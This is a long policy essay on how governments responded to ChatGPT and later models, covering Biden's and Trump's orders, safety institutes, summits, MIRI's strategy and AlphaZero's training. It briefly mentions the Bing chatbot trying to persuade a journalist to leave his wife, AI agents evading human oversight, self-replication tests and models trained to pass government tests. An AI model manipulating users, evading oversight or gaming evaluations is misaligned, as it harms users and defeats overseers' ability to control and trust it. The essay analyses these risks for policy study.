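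*The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed, describes how he hosted Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two colleagues for a briefing in the spring. Reed was then starting to think that the public might not be worried enough. At the time, there was a commotion over ChatGPT and the Bing chatbot, which had tried to persuade Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, to leave his wife. Buchanan also singles out Roose's article as the moment when AI reached a new group of people without technical training.

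Much of this supports the fourth premise in a looser form. Biden was struck by generative AI in general, including image and voice software that does not hold conversations, and much of what he feared was fraud and fakery. People also tend to remember a vivid demonstration better than a series of memos, so these recollections may overstate its influence and understate that of the staff work around it. Even so, the accounts suggest that the White House would not have produced the same order in October 2023 if no such products had existed. Biden told his chief of staff, "We can't move at a normal government pace", and a meeting to settle the text, scheduled for 30 minutes, ran to 70 in the same month as the Hamas attack on Israel and a mass shooting in the United States.

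### Bills and speeches before and after

Recollections can be wrong, so counts of what legislators said and did are a useful check. The table gives Stanford HAI's figures for 2022, which ended a month after ChatGPT's release, and for 2023.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings, 80 countries | 1,247 | 2,175 |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 88 | 181 |
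| AI bills proposed in US states | 61 | 150 |
| US federal regulations related to AI | 16 | 25 |
| AI laws passed, 128 countries | 39 | 28 |

Stanford HAI attributes the rise in mentions and in congressional bills to ChatGPT and similar systems, but legislators had already been talking more about AI for years. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) recorded more mentions in the US Congress and the British Parliament in 2020, though fewer in Canada's. The *2023 AI Index Report* (2023) found that mentions in 81 countries grew nearly 6.5 times between 2016 and 2022, an average of about 37 per cent a year. At that rate, the total would have risen from 1,247 in 2022 to about 1,700 in 2023, so the earlier trend accounts for roughly half of the increase and something new accounts for the rest.

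This calculation is rough, because the two reports cover slightly different countries and a six-year average hides variation between years. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) found that mentions rose by only 21 per cent in 2024, across 75 countries, and this slower growth makes a one-off effect in 2023 more likely.

The doubling of congressional bills is weaker evidence than it looks because a new Congress began in January 2023. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so members introduce many more in the first year of a Congress than in the second. Some of the 181 bills would have been introduced even without ChatGPT, and only one of the 181 became law.

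Worldwide, countries passed fewer AI laws than the year before, and Stanford HAI judged that only two of the 28 were fundamentally about AI. Most laws take longer than a year to write, so the fall does not rule out an effect from ChatGPT. But in this first year, legislatures mainly debated and proposed laws, while presidents and ministers, who can act without a vote, took most of the concrete steps.

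Research on individual parliaments has not settled the question. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, uses data starting in 2023 on the grounds that generative AI had created a new political environment by then. That may well be true, but the study cannot test it without speeches from before 2023.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) compares opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers before and after ChatGPT, starting in the early 2010s. It suggests that the debate became more substantive and more concerned with risk. But its preliminary findings are that academics led the debate and politicians stayed relatively quiet, so widespread public attention to a product does not necessarily lead politicians to discuss it.

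### ChatGPT as a focusing event

In political science, a focusing event is one that suddenly pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, focusing events are sudden, rare and harmful, and they reveal policy failures, mobilise people who want change and open a "window of opportunity". The idea comes from the work of John Kingdon, who described policymaking as three largely separate streams: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as the public mood and who holds office. Policy changes when somebody joins the three while a window is open. Because windows close, proposals that already exist when one opens have a great advantage.

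ChatGPT's release was sudden, and nothing quite like it had happened before, but it does not meet the harm requirement for a focusing event. People can see the damage from an earthquake or an oil spill, whereas they had to infer future harm from what ChatGPT could do. If it still worked as a focusing event, that would mean governments can respond to a demonstration without waiting for an accident, which matters for the early-warning argument. The Bing chatbot's threats came closer to the usual pattern, although nobody was physically hurt.

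Before 2023, American officials made little use of focusing events. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* examined 63 strategic documents on AI that the federal government curated between 2016 and 2020. It found minimal attention to such events or to indicators that would emphasise social and ethical concerns.

In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) apply Kingdon's framework to ChatGPT and treat its launch as a focusing event. The change they describe is a further concentration of power in large technology companies. Their argument gives reason to doubt that an open policy window helps the people who raised the alarm. The companies that had built the models also understood them best, and the White House began its response by asking seven of them for promises.

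*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also uses the term, but mainly to mean a media event, a carefully staged occasion that draws public attention and lets people argue about what a technology means. The low-key research release of November 2022 does not fit that description very well. The study gives better reasons for the reaction, including that people find AI-written text harder to recognise than AI-made images, and that Microsoft soon built ChatGPT's abilities into widely used products. Both works assume that ChatGPT drew attention and address other questions, so they are more useful for describing the causal claim than for testing it.

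### Whether the product or the people changed minds

If the mood in government changed after ChatGPT, the cause may have been the product itself or the experts who spoke up after its release. People who worry about AI have argued about which it was, because the answer affects what they should do next. In a 2025 LessWrong post, *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau called on safety researchers at AI companies to say openly that they would prefer a ban on building AGI to the current race.

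One commenter, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, agreed. He blamed something close to pluralistic ignorance, in which nearly everyone takes their cue from everyone else. He argued that quiet influence from within therefore achieves little and may strengthen the taboo against speaking honestly. In Washington, for example, he said people had relied on influencing policy from the inside, but a big shift in the Overton window (the range of ideas that people treat as respectable) displaced that approach after ChatGPT.

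Another commenter asked in what sense it had been swept away, and said the example seemed to show instead that groups change their minds when they see certain kinds of evidence. A public demonstration of highly capable AI, which anybody could try, had set off the shift. On that reading, we can learn little from the episode about whether a few brave people can change a group's mind by speaking out.

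The commenter said that the case for speaking out would be stronger if the change had resulted from the open letter or the statement on extinction, but did not know to what extent it had. Even if it had, policymakers might have acted because they learned how many experts were worried, rather than because the letter or statement broke a taboo.

The order of events suggests that ChatGPT started the change in governments' behaviour. Yudkowsky and others had warned of extinction for about twenty years without moving governments, and the warnings that did move them came from people who had just seen the new models. When Bengio explained why he had signed the open letter, he said that machines could now "converse with us and pretend to be human beings". ChatGPT therefore helped to produce the expert warnings, and treating the two as separate causes underestimates its effect.

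People learned about the risk of extinction from the experts rather than from using ChatGPT. The measures governments took reflect both influences fairly well. The American order's provisions on labelling respond to the fake images and voices that Biden had seen and heard. The Bletchley summit, as Ord describes it, focused explicitly on existential risk, which the experts had been talking about since May. Without the experts, governments would probably still have acted in 2023, but more on fraud, copyright and jobs and less on the danger of losing control of AI.

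### How MIRI changed its strategy

MIRI's change of strategy is useful evidence because MIRI had long thought government action too unlikely to be worth much effort. It had spent most of its existence on technical research and on persuading technical people, and it had placed more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement to stop. In January 2024 it announced that its main aim was now to make the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Public communication would come second, in support of that aim, and research would probably come third.

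MIRI's two reasons were that it had lost hope that researchers would solve the technical problem in time, and that it had gained some hope that governments might listen. According to the announcement, recent developments such as ChatGPT had apparently widened what many groups, including policymakers, were willing to discuss, and the quality of the discussion had also improved. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide stop to large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

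Later in 2023, MIRI's chief executive attended one of the US Senate's private forums on AI. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened it by asking everyone present for their probability that AI would lead to a doomsday scenario. At the beginning of the year, MIRI would not have predicted anything like this.

MIRI gives ChatGPT only part of the credit. It describes the public statements by Hinton and Bengio as seeming "pivotal", and lists the statement on extinction alongside them. It also thinks its own efforts had some success, a claim that deserves the most caution. The rest of the account is more persuasive because MIRI effectively admits that it had misjudged people, much as its staff member had written in 2023.

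MIRI still thought that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, and chose it because every other plan looked worse. One staff member disagreed in a footnote, expecting more from influencing decision-makers at the laboratories, and from research that regulators could use, than from regulation in the next one to three years. MIRI had seen a change in what senators would discuss, but their questions about doomsday did not show that they would vote for legislation.

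### Which explanation fits which measure

The two remaining explanations are that advocates and officials had spent years preparing proposals, and that governments wanted an advantage over rivals. Preparation accounts well for the form and speed of the response. The EU could write rules for general-purpose models in 2023 because it already had a bill to put them in, and Buchanan says that he and others had worked out the theory behind the export controls by 2019 and 2020. The Washington Examiner presents a nonprofit with ties to the technology industry as another influence on the Biden administration's AI policy. But preparation does not explain well why so many proposals advanced in 2023, since proposals can wait for a decade.

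Rivalry best explains the export controls, and it contributed to most of the later measures. Boak and O'Brien report that Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, hoped the Bletchley summit would make Britain a centre for AI safety. The taskforce that preceded the British institute was also meant to help the country build and adopt AI. ChatGPT probably strengthened these motives too, because it showed how much money and power were at stake.

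Seeing what AI could do did not always make governments more careful. In August 2023 China softened its draft rules on generative AI. According to Stanford HAI, the draft had required companies to ensure that their training data was true and accurate, while the revised rules required only effective measures to improve that data and encouraged the technology's development.

The table compares the explanations with the main measures. The last column is a judgement based on dates and officials' statements, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without ChatGPT.

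| Measure | Under way before ChatGPT? | Best-supported causes | ChatGPT's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls, October 2022 | Yes, from 2021 | Rivalry with China; scaling laws and GPT-3 | None |
| Seven companies' promises, July 2023 | Apparently not | Alarm about generative AI | Large |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Only some of its concerns, such as civil rights | Biden's experience of AI products; advisers and advocates | Large |
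| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No | Expert warnings; British ambition | Large but mostly indirect |
| UK and US safety institutes, November 2023 | No | Expert warnings; alarm about new models | Large but mostly indirect |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, December 2023 | Yes, in a weaker form | Earlier negotiations, then public attention | Moderate |

"Large" here means that the measure would probably have come later or looked different, not that it would never have come. OpenAI would probably have released GPT-4 in some form even without ChatGPT. If OpenAI had never built a free chatbot, another company might well have done so within a year or two, and the alarm would have started then. This is consistent with the early-warning argument, which depends on the public being able to use language models, not on any one product. A year's delay would still have mattered, because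 on METR's figures for models released since 2023, the length of task that the best models could complete would have grown almost sevenfold in that time.

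## Whether governments used the time

The fifth premise of the early-warning argument is that the measures governments took were useful. From December 2023 to December 2026, governments mostly learned how to test AI models and collected promises from the companies that build them. Outside the European Union, they imposed few legal duties on those companies, and the United States cancelled its main one. Official interest fell in 2025 and returned in 2026, after models became good enough at hacking to threaten government computers.

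Responses to a warning differ in how much they protect people. Attention, in the form of speeches, hearings and summits, takes little effort and can end when the news coverage does. Capacity, meaning the staff, equipment and access a government needs to examine a model, lasts longer, but testers who find a danger may have no power to stop it. A voluntary promise works only as long as the company wants to keep it. Binding protection, either an enforced law or a practical defence such as repaired software, works even if a company or an attacker refuses to cooperate.

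### The summits after Bletchley

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most specific promises. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to publish frameworks stating what level of risk from their models would be intolerable and how they would stay below it. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Many published frameworks, which gave outsiders a standard to judge them against. But each company chose its own limits and could later revise them, and no government had the power to punish a company for breaking its commitments.

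The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, had "action" in its title instead of "safety". Axios reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration, which critics had already faulted for lacking enforceable commitments. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, whereas the British government complained that the text said too little about national security. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Axios that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that countries seemed to be cooperating less.

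In February 2026 governments met in New Delhi for an "impact" summit, where safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes. Much of the programme was about spreading the benefits of AI to more countries. That is a reasonable aim, but the summits had begun little more than two years earlier as a response to the risk of catastrophe, which was now one item among many.

### Rules that came late or did not last

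President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* (2026). The order, which included a duty to share test results, had lasted less than fifteen months. Biden had issued it without a vote in Congress, so Trump could revoke it immediately.

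The first two safety institutes both survived under new names. In February 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the companies' main contact for voluntary testing. Both institutes kept studying the risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. AISI also kept studying loss of control, including through tests of self-replication, so the British government changed its message more than its testing.

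The rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act are the main binding measure. They took effect in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Act lets the European Commission fine companies for breaking them from August 2026. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, after the rules took effect but before the Commission could impose fines. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate requirements for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. Those requirements cover uses such as screening job applicants, so delaying them matters more for everyday harms than for dangerous autonomy. In the United States, California passed a law in 2025 covering the largest developers.

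### What the institutes built

The British government gave the taskforce that became AISI an initial £100 million, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. AISI had tested more than 30 systems by October 2025, and companies gave it early access to some of the most important ones, including Mythos Preview.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge the institute highly effective. They report that it found dozens of vulnerabilities in leading models before release and recruited excellent technical staff for less than industry pays. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use its free testing software, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. The number of vulnerabilities found shows that the testers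 did useful work, but nobody knows how many they missed.

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Before winning the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but more than two years later AISI still relied on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, the White House asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days, but the episode showed that a foreign government could interrupt Britain's main source of warning with a request.

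Early access also has to leave enough time for repairs. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap between open models and the best closed ones had been six to ten months. If the newer figure applied to Mythos Preview, an open model with similar skills would be available some time between August and November 2026, and defenders had until then to make repairs.

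### The American testing order of June 2026

Mythos Preview brought the American government back to the subject. In May, Hassabis called it "a good warning shot across the bow", and Axios' *DeepMind CEO* described a possible executive order requiring companies to have new models tested before release. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from technology leaders and from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

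On 2 June, Trump signed an order that sets up a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking. The result determines whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the framework is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no mandatory licensing.

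Mitchell calls the signed order scaled back, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the postponed draft nearly identical to it. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, helps explain the disagreement. It found that most of the text stayed the same, with two notable differences. The final version gave the Secretary of Commerce a part in the consultations and cut the government's maximum period of access from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The shorter period could matter a good deal, since researchers had to build harder tests before they could tell how large an advance Mythos Preview was.

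The order does more for practical defence. It tells federal agencies to strengthen their systems and to give hospitals, small banks and local utilities better access to security tools. The Treasury is to run a clearinghouse in which AI companies and the operators of essential services find software flaws, decide which are most urgent and distribute fixes. These measures can reduce harm whichever company's model an attacker uses, provided the operators take part.

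Outsiders could not easily judge the testing arrangements. The administration finished the framework in August but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration may have good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, since a company could train its model to pass them. But withholding the whole framework makes it harder for voters to know whether companies are cooperating.

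Trump's own statements about AI were mixed. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It would consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and the AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

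The American government reacted faster in 2026 than in 2023 but asked less of companies. Biden signed his order eleven months after ChatGPT came out, while Trump signed his within two months of Mythos Preview. Biden's order required developers to hand over test results, whereas Trump's lets officials examine the model itself, which is better evidence, but only if the developer agrees.

### Burnham's call for human control

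Andy Burnham, who had become Britain's prime minister in July, said in September that he would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a global agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes measures the government announced on 12 October. In two pilot projects, officials had used advanced AI to find and fix over 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, and they would now extend this work. They also began planning for a serious incident involving AI agents, which might spread faster and further than the emergencies governments are used to. The government had not yet decided on any legal changes, but it would consider whether its Cyber Security and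 Resilience Bill should deal with the risk that AI systems evade human oversight, and how organisations could report near misses.

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned the prime minister about companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They stressed that they were highly uncertain, but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

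Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee on 30 November and called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the compact's four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of criminals' hands. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

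An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before had forced services offline and given these plans some urgency. It came only about six weeks after the government had described its thousand repairs. Burnham said that AI had probably assisted the attackers and that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Investigators had not finished their work, and such counts depend on how well officials can recognise the use of AI. But if the figures are even roughly right, the defences were not keeping up with the attacks.

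The government's budget set aside another £500 million for testing advanced AI, using AI in cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That is far more than the original taskforce had, though only part of it will go to testing. The cyber bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with larger fines for breaking the rules. A law aimed at AI developers seemed likely to take longer. According to Business Quarter, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. He hopes to agree them at the leaders' summit in November 2027, but acknowledged that the world could not wait that long.

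The table sorts the main measures by the kind of response they represent.

| Measure | Kind of response | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US duty to share test results, October 2023 | Binding | Revoked in January 2025 |
| UK institute, November 2023 | Capacity | Larger, but without power to demand access |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Voluntary promises | Companies set and revise their own limits |
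| EU duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | Binding | In force |
| US early access to models, June 2026 | Voluntary promises and some capacity | Depends on each developer's consent |
| US and UK software repairs, 2026 | Practical defence | Under way |
| US Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Attention | Two months old |
| Manchester Compact, announced November 2026 | Attention | Planned for 2027 |

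Only two of these measures put legal duties on the companies that build the most capable models, and one of them no longer exists.

### The argument that warnings rarely produce a fitting response

Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, predicted something like this in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022), a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. He treated COVID-19 as a practice run for AI. Early in 2021 he had urged people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, to do all they could to make governments act sensibly on biological risks. One test was whether countries would ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen deadlier or more infectious to study it.

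Soares thought this should have been far easier than controlling AI. A pandemic had just killed millions and cost trillions of dollars. The research had few defenders and made nobody rich, and governments often funded it themselves. In AI, enormous commercial interests favour going ahead, and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. Yet by his account the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". He saw little reason to expect governments to handle AI properly after only a warning if they could not respond properly to an easier problem after a disaster.

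Ord reached a similar judgement about the pandemic in his 2024 talk. Biosecurity specialists had expected a cycle of panic and neglect, with too much caution at first and too little later. They planned to use the panic to secure money that politicians could not easily take back. But the panic never came, and spending on defences against future pandemics was weak in Britain and even weaker in the United States. Ord also observed that people united against the common threat for only a few months before dividing along familiar political lines.

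Many readers of Soares's post thought he had concluded too much from one case. One listed problems that governments had handled well: they fixed the Y2K computer date fault before 2000, they track dangerous asteroids, and the American Nunn–Lugar programme helped secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. This reader thought how well governments respond depends on features of the problem, such as whether it could harm the decision-makers themselves, whether a remedy already exists and whether the harm comes at a definite moment.

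Those features explain the record of 2026 rather well. Hacking threatens ministers' own departments, and engineers know how to repair software, so governments found money and gave orders. Loss of control has no agreed remedy and no known date, and governments responded with principles and committees. Y2K, by contrast, had a fixed deadline, and no company profited from leaving the fault in place. Another reader quoted Yudkowsky's argument that AI is a harder problem than nuclear weapons because it produces more wealth as it becomes more powerful, and nobody knows how powerful it would have to be to turn catastrophic.

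A defender of Soares replied that Soares had never claimed governments always fail. In Soares's view, AI demands a better performance than any government has given, so evidence that they sometimes do well is not enough. The disagreement is partly about how hard the problem is. The record since 2023 offers some hope if preventing a disaster takes only good testing, secure computers and a few months' delay at the right moment, but nothing governments have done comes close to the years-long worldwide halt that MIRI believes is necessary.

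Soares took seriously the objection that the campaigners were too junior. Twenty years later, people with the same views might hold important posts and be able to use the next crisis. But he doubted that sensible advisers would make much difference even then. Britain has since provided a partial test. Three years after its founding, the institute's directors could write to the prime minister and have him repeat their conclusions in Parliament the next day. But the prime minister had already planned to put AI on the G20 agenda, and he has yet to turn their advice into law.

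Another reply reported that people who campaign for legislation normally expect it to take six to ten years. If that period began with ChatGPT's release, new laws would arrive between late 2028 and late 2032. The EU was quicker, but its first duties on general-purpose models still came 51 months after the Commission's proposal. Christiano's three years of high risk end in November 2029, so a country that starts work on a law in 2027 would probably be too late for the danger he describes. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter to Burnham, adds that if AI speeds up its own development, progress could outpace people's ability to measure it and test safeguards.

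A comment on Soares's post linked to a prediction market that now looks too pessimistic about warnings. It gave only a 7 per cent chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. ChatGPT came out within weeks, and by the following May Bengio and Hinton had both signed the statement on extinction.

### Whether institutions outlast attention

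In a 2023 online discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter thought the new concern about AI might last only about a year. Dangerously capable agents would then arrive two to four years later, and people would dismiss them as an old problem from 2023 until it was too late. Another commenter replied that the public would probably worry more as companies released more powerful systems. The first answered that people had stopped worrying about COVID-19 much faster than the danger fell, and concluded that concern about AI might spike but would not grow steadily.

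The prediction that concern would fade describes governments in 2025 fairly well, but it was wrong about the public. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was the same in June 2026 as in August 2023. Governments also treated Mythos Preview as a new development when it appeared. Burnham told Parliament it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office.

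The institutes helped bring attention back because they kept working while politicians were focused on other things. AISI survived an election, a change of prime minister and a change of name, and its staff were ready to test Mythos Preview when it arrived. The essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes the same point about individuals. Its author understood at once what it meant that a computer could talk, but only because of years spent working out what such an event would imply. The author thinks several other warnings failed because even the experts disagreed at the time about what was happening. A government without its own experts has to settle those disagreements during a crisis.

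An institution can survive without being competent, though. Ord thought very highly of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before the pandemic, but both disappointed him. One explanation he had heard was that they had lost their skills over decades of never having to prove them. AISI is less exposed to that risk because it constantly practises testing on new models. But no institute, including AISI, has had to practise stopping a dangerous system, so Britain's new planning for incidents with AI agents deserves more attention than it got.

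### Adaptation or indifference

Gradual exposure to AI could teach people to guard against it, or it could make them stop noticing. Habituation, the fading of a reaction to something that keeps happening, is useful when the thing is harmless. But each new AI model may seem only slightly more alarming than the last, so that nobody ever finds a moment to object. A sudden shock might provoke action or, if it were too strange, disbelief.

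Opinion polls alone cannot show whether people worry less because they are better protected or because they have got used to the danger. The difference shows in what people do. The table lists some observations that would help to distinguish the two explanations, along with the record so far.

| What to observe | Sign of adaptation | Sign of indifference | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
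| Response to a new incident | Faster and stronger than last time | Slower or weaker | Faster in the US, but with less compulsion |
| Money between scares | Steady or rising | Falls when the news fades | British institute kept going; large new sums followed the attacks of 2026 |
| Timing of plans | Agreed before the incident | Improvised after it | Mostly after |
| Public support for controls | Stays high even if worry falls | Falls along with worry | Worry and support both high in the US |

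These observations suggest that Americans have not become indifferent, and that governments have adapted more in cybersecurity than in any other area. Responses are hard to compare fairly over time because the incidents are getting worse. A government that responds twice as strongly to an incident ten times as serious is doing more than before, but it has become less sensitive. Researchers would need to compare responses to incidents of similar severity, which requires a reliable record of minor incidents as well as those that reach the newspapers.

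The near-miss reports that Britain is considering could supply such a record. If organisations had to report every case in which an AI agent got past its controls, researchers could see whether similar problems were fixed faster each year or whether staff began to treat them as routine. Survey researchers could also run a controlled test, showing one group a series of slowly worsening incidents and another group only the last of them, then asking both what they would pay or give up for protection. If the first group offered less, gradual exposure would have dulled their response. If they offered more, or chose better measures, they would have learned from the earlier incidents.

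## What would have happened with reinforcement-learning agents kept in laboratories

The claim that the world was lucky to get chatbots compares them with general-purpose agents that no laboratory ever built, so the evidence has to come from smaller agents that were built and from their builders' stated intentions. That evidence suggests that a laboratory could have made a capable agent much more advanced in secret, giving the public very little warning. Chatbots provide much less extra warning when compared with agents that a laboratory demonstrates publicly, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. A slow international programme, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says he would have preferred, might have given more warning than chatbots did.

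### Two ways for an agent to be opaque

People who call game-playing agents opaque may mean that a laboratory keeps them secret, or that laypeople can watch them and still not know how to interpret what they see. AlphaGo was not secret, since a vast audience watched its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. But professional commentators thought its most famous move, the 37th of the second game, was a mistake (Google DeepMind, 2026), and the move proved decisive only about a hundred moves later. Most viewers could judge AlphaGo only by the result, so they learned that a machine had won at Go but not what its successors might do outside the game.

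The following winter, DeepMind secretly tested an updated AlphaGo in unofficial online games. Fortune (2017) reported that it played through accounts called Magister and Master and won all 60 games. One of the losers was Ke Jie, then the world's top player. According to Scientific American, players suspected that Master was an AI program, and on 4 January 2017 Hassabis announced that it was a new version of AlphaGo. DeepMind chose when to tell people, but AlphaGo could hardly have kept beating the world's best players for long without arousing suspicion.

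Secrecy reduces warning time by lengthening the release lag. When an agent is public but hard to interpret, warning time shrinks because outsiders take notice at a higher level of ability, with fewer doublings left before the danger arrives. Publishing more shortens the lag but does little to make agents easier to interpret. Nobody can easily read a neural network's reasoning from its weights, but this is true of language models too, so it does not favour either path.

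### How quickly AlphaZero and the Atari agent improved

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, gives the best reason to think that an agent could become very strong before outsiders noticed. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from nothing but the rules. It began with random weights and played both sides of every game, using the same cycle of search and training as AlphaGo Zero. For each position the network produced a set of probabilities for the possible moves, **p**, and a prediction of the result, *v*. Training adjusted the weights to reduce this quantity:

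*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), and **π** is the move probabilities that the look-ahead search produced. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, and the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and the search's. The last term discourages large weights, θ, and the constant *c* sets how strongly. AlphaZero generated both *z* and **π** by playing against itself, so its developers needed no human games, customers or outside opponents.

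AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. It overtook the champion shogi program in under two hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. A fuller evaluation in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) found a similar result over 1,000 games, with 155 wins and 6 losses. It reports that AlphaZero took 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, whereas the earlier paper reported eight.

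Hassabis told the interviewer Cleo Abram in April 2026 that he had once watched the chess training live (Versolexis transcribed the conversation). The program played at random in the morning, and at lunchtime he could just about compete with it. By teatime it was better than any grandmaster, and by dinner better than the world champion. He remembered about 17 generations of the program, each trained on the games of the one before. The 2017 paper instead describes a single network that DeepMind updated continually, which would make the rise even smoother than he remembered.

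So steady progress does not guarantee warning. AlphaZero improved in small steps, but all of them happened within a working day. Even if a laboratory published every result within a month, the public would have read about a four-hour rise weeks after it ended. The second premise of the early-warning argument must therefore require small steps that are spread out over time, because people need time between them to learn from them.

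DeepMind's first Atari agent surprised its builders. At a Stanford event in 2026, Hassabis recalled teaching it to play Pong, a simple bat-and-ball game, from the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen (transcript in McDowell, 2026). The agent kept losing 21–0 to the game's built-in opponent for what felt like six months, though he said it may have been two. Money was running out, and he wondered whether the company had started ten or twenty years too early. Then the agent won a point, possibly by luck, and soon it was winning many points and then whole games.

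Hassabis was recalling events from about fifteen years earlier, and his account covers months in which the team tried more than one approach, not the steady training of a single agent. The score probably made the change look more sudden than it was. An agent that gets its bat a little closer to the ball each day scores nothing until it starts hitting the ball. Measuring that distance might have revealed progress early, but someone who saw only the results of games would have had no reason to pay attention until the agent was nearly good enough to win.

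Neither case shows that a general agent could become dangerous in a day. AlphaZero's speed depended on the 5,000 specialised chips DeepMind used to generate its games. One chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many as they did in four hours. AlphaZero's speed also depended on practising in a perfect simulation. It had trained on about 1.2 billion positions, counting repeats, by the time it overtook Stockfish. An agent that met one real situation every second would need 39 years to collect as many. Running thousands of copies at once would help, but nobody can simulate a company or a city as accurately as a chessboard.

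AlphaZero was also narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and acknowledged in its 2018 announcement that very highly skilled systems often fail when the task changes slightly. In a 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord guessed that language models were thousands of times more general than AlphaZero. An agent able to cope with the real world would more plausibly have taken years to develop, but it could still have gone from useless to formidable between one public announcement and the next.

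### Whether the laboratories would have kept quiet

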